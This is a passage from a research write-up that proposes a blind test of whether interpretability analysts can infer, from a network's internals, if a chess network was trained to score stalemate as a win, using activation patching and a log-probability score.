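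The most useful variant counts stalemate as a win for the player who forces it, as in shatranj, a medieval ancestor of chess. This variant has the same legal moves as ordinary chess and differs only in how it scores that one kind of final position. This fits the definition in *f3mi's shortform*, where the online commenter f3mi asks how to infer the goal of a fine-tuned chess model and defines a goal as a simple description of the final state an agent wants.

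The rule change affected how the network finished its games. Of the games won, 37.2% ended in stalemate rather than checkmate. Tomašev and colleagues caution that this overstates how much the rule matters, because AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could have given checkmate. Kramnik, who assessed the variants for the study, thought the rule hardly changed openings and middlegames and mainly affected certain endgames.

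*VAM* (2026) provides another contrast in its study of how to train chess models that write their moves as text. For each move, some models received a reward of $w+\tfrac12 d$ and others only $w$, with Stockfish estimating the probabilities. These rewards correspond to $t=\tfrac12$ and $t=0$, the two goals that differ on the fortress and the gamble.

A short literature search found no blind test of goal inference on chess networks, though one may exist. The closest was a blind comparison of features by Lin and colleagues, who hid the attention patterns that would have made some features easier to understand. But the players judged whether the features were consistent, not what the network's goal was.

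The "AI chess" directory on gwern.net lists *A Contrastive Analysis of Features in Twin Toy Transformers That (play) Chess*, which presumably compares two small networks. The entry gives no author, date or result, and the title doesn't indicate whether the networks have different goals. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) compares a position with later positions in a line of play, not networks with different goals.

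### A blind test with stalemate

A blind test could use small networks trained under the two stalemate rules. Let $u$ be the worth of stalemating the opponent. In ordinary chess $u=\tfrac12$, and in the variant $u=1$. Being stalemated is worth $1-u$. If a move leads to a win by checkmate with probability $w$, to a draw of another kind with probability $d$, to stalemating the opponent with probability $z$, and to being stalemated with probability $y$, its worth is

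$$U_u=w+\tfrac12 d+u\,z+(1-u)\,y.$$

The two goals should lead to different choices in positions like these:

| Position | Move | Worth in ordinary chess | Worth in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7; Black has a king on e8 | King to e6, stalemate | ½ | 1 |
| | Any other king move | ½ | ½ |
| White has a king on g6 and a rook on a7; Black has a king on h8 | Rook to g7, stalemate | ½ | 1 |
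| | Rook to a8, checkmate | 1 | 1 |
| A losing player can force their own stalemate | Be stalemated | ½ | 0 |
| | Play on, with a 20% chance of a draw | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the pawn ending, the variant network should choose the stalemate, while an ordinary network's goal doesn't favor any move. In the rook ending, the ordinary network should avoid the stalemate, while the variant network's goal doesn't favor avoiding it. The two networks must make opposite choices only in the last position.

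Researchers train ten networks of the same size from different random weights, tossing a coin to choose the stalemate rule each one is trained under. A referee keeps the results of the tosses. The analyst receives the weights but not the training logs or the search code, because the search code scores stalemates explicitly. A single pair of networks wouldn't be enough, both because a guess would be right half the time and because separately trained networks differ for reasons unrelated to their goals, as AlphaZero's replies to the Ruy Lopez showed.

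The analyst can run the ten networks only on a shared set of openings and middlegames in which stalemate is far away. The referee keeps the endgames for later. The analyst also gets one extra network, labelled as ordinary, for developing methods, and can run it on any position.

As a baseline, a second analyst sees the same shared positions but receives only the networks' move probabilities. This analyst cannot choose the positions. If they could, a few endgames like those in the table would probably reveal the rule, and seeing the internals would add little.

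Even on the shared positions, the moves may contain some clues about the goal. Tomašev and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two AlphaZero networks assigned to the same opening lines. Over the first 20 moves, counting both players, a typical line was about 12 or 13 times as probable under the network that produced it as under the other. This was the smallest difference from ordinary chess among the variants they compared, and some of it may be chance variation between training runs.

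Piece values are another possible clue. The study estimated that a rook was worth 5.63 pawns and a queen 9.5 in ordinary chess, but only 4.76 and 8.96 when stalemate counts as a win, perhaps because an extra pawn can then win endings that would otherwise be drawn. The second analyst could therefore check how readily each network gives up a rook for five pawns. But these values are rough averages, and the rook's value also fell to 5.02 in the variant without castling, so the analyst could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

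The first analyst uses the practice network to look for the layer and squares that hold information about whether a move would cause stalemate. For each of the ten networks, they record their estimate of the probability that it counts stalemate as a win. They also record a prediction of what will happen when the referee changes the stalemate information, specifying the layer, the squares and the minimum size of the effect. They must finish all this before anyone runs the ten networks on the reserved endgames.

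The rook ending can provide a suitable pair of positions, one with an added black pawn on e5 and one without. With the pawn, moving the rook to g7 no longer causes stalemate, because the pawn can move, and White still wins. The referee runs each network on the position with the pawn, then patches in activations from the position without it. Patching the squares around Black's king, rather than e5, should make the network treat the rook move as stalemate without simply removing the pawn.

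The analyst might predict that in an ordinary network this will reduce the log odds of the move to g7 over the slower winning move to b7 by at least 1, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 27%. In a variant network, the log odds should hardly change, because both moves still win. As a control, the referee would patch in activations from a position with the pawn on e4, where it can also move.

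The patch could also have no effect on a variant network because it failed to transfer the information. The referee therefore needs positions where stalemate is better than the alternatives only under the variant rule. In these positions, the same kind of patch should make the stalemating move more likely in a variant network but not in an ordinary one.

These patches change what the network represents about a move's result, and its response shows how much it values that result. A more ambitious intervention would try to change the value itself, making an ordinary network treat stalemate as a win without affecting how it recognises stalemate or how well it plays otherwise. If this worked, the network should start choosing stalemate in the reserved pawn endings.

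**The score.** Let $p_i$ be the probability that an analyst gave to the correct rule for network $i$. The score is

$$S=\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\ln p_i .$$

An analyst who always answers 50% scores −0.69. If the second analyst assigned the correct rule a probability of 70% every time and the first assigned it 95%, their scores would be −0.36 and −0.05, and the difference of 0.31 would measure what the internals added. Someone who guessed would label at least nine of the ten networks correctly only about 1% of the time. The referee should also count how many predictions about patching came true, because an analyst could identify the rule correctly for the wrong reasons.

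The test is harder if the analyst doesn't know that the networks differ in how they value stalemate. The researchers could include networks with other goals, such as one that gives draws no value, and ask the analyst to describe each network's goal. This version of the test would be more like the language-model audits.

### What passing the test would show

If an analyst passed and did clearly better than the one who saw only moves, we would know that these networks' internals contain usable evidence about how they value stalemate. The correct predictions about patching would also make it less likely that the analyst had found a pattern that just happens to accompany one of the rules.

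The referee's key records how training scored stalemate, which may differ from what the network learned to pursue. A variant network might choose stalemate only in familiar kinds of endings, as the CoinRun agent pursued the coin only where it usually appeared. The referee therefore has to use the reserved positions to check the key as well as the analyst's answer. If a network trained to value stalemate ignores it in most of those positions, an analyst's answer that the network is ordinary may be more accurate than the key.

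Passing would be weaker evidence about T82, because its developers trained it to match a search and didn't choose a goal for it to represent. A goal that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that training produced by accident. The analyst in the basic test also considers only two possibilities, both about the result of the game, so passing wouldn't show that they could discover an unexpected preference for keeping the queen or recognise that a network has no represented goal.

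Researchers could reduce this gap by planting many kinds of goals and including some networks trained only to imitate players. An analyst who did well on all these networks could then make predictions about T82, such as how its choice between the fortress and the gamble will change when someone raises its estimate of the gamble's winning chances. The prediction could turn out to be wrong even though there is no answer key for T82's goal. A correct prediction would be evidence against any goal that implied a different choice, but it wouldn't distinguish between goals that implied the same one.
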